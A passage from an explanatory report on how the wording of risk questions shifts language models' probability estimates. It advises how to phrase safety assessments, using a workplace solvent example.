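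The lasting inconsistencies also differed from question to question and mostly had no common direction. If the same is true of questions about harm and no harm, a company can't measure the gap once and subtract it from every later assessment. It would have to repeat the check for each important decision.

A large gap between a model's direct estimate and its assembled one is still a useful warning. In all seven models, direct estimates that differed more from the assembled ones also tended to be further from the correct answer, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly inevitable, because two very different answers can't both be right. The link may be weaker for risks near 1%, which the study did not cover.

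### Choosing the wording

The simplest policy is to name the harm in every assessment, as in "a 0.8% chance of injuring at least one worker in the first year". The reader can then compare the figure with the limit without subtracting anything or working out what a "not" applies to. Using the same wording each time also makes solvents easier to compare. But asking every question the same way hides any inconsistency in the model's answers, so the company should still run the check with other wordings, even if its reports use only one.

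Naming the harm may also alarm readers, because it draws attention to the injury. The evidence on this is mixed, since positive wording increased concern in only one of the two climate experiments that measured it. Some concern may be appropriate if the harm is severe and the factory can prepare for it. The assessment can give the current solvent's risk beside the new one's, so that readers don't reject every product with a risk above zero.

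Adding a number to every probability phrase shows readers what the writer means by "unlikely". The number should come first, because the order affects how readers understand the estimate. However, a number can look more reliable than it is. A model may write 0.8% by repeating a learned pattern, and for a catastrophe that has never happened, there is no record of outcomes to test the estimate against. A range such as "0.8% to 1.5%" shows how much the answer varies with wording, but it leaves out any error common to all the answers. An assessment should therefore also describe the evidence behind the number.

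A writer can also state both probabilities, such as a 0.8% chance of harm and a 99.2% chance of no harm. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a standard sentence with both figures removed most of the effect of framing on models' advice. But stating both makes a long list of hazards harder to read. It can also give false confidence, because the two figures will always agree if the model calculates the second by subtracting the first from 100%. In the solvent example, the writer could equally have started from the other answer and written 98.5% and 1.5%, but only one of the two pairs would put the solvent within the limit.

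The most useful sentence for the officer's decision would probably name the harm, give the range and state the limit: "The chance of injuring at least one worker in the first year is 0.8% to 1.5%, depending on the wording of the question; the limit is 1%." Unlike "likely safe", this shows her that the decision is too close to leave to the model.
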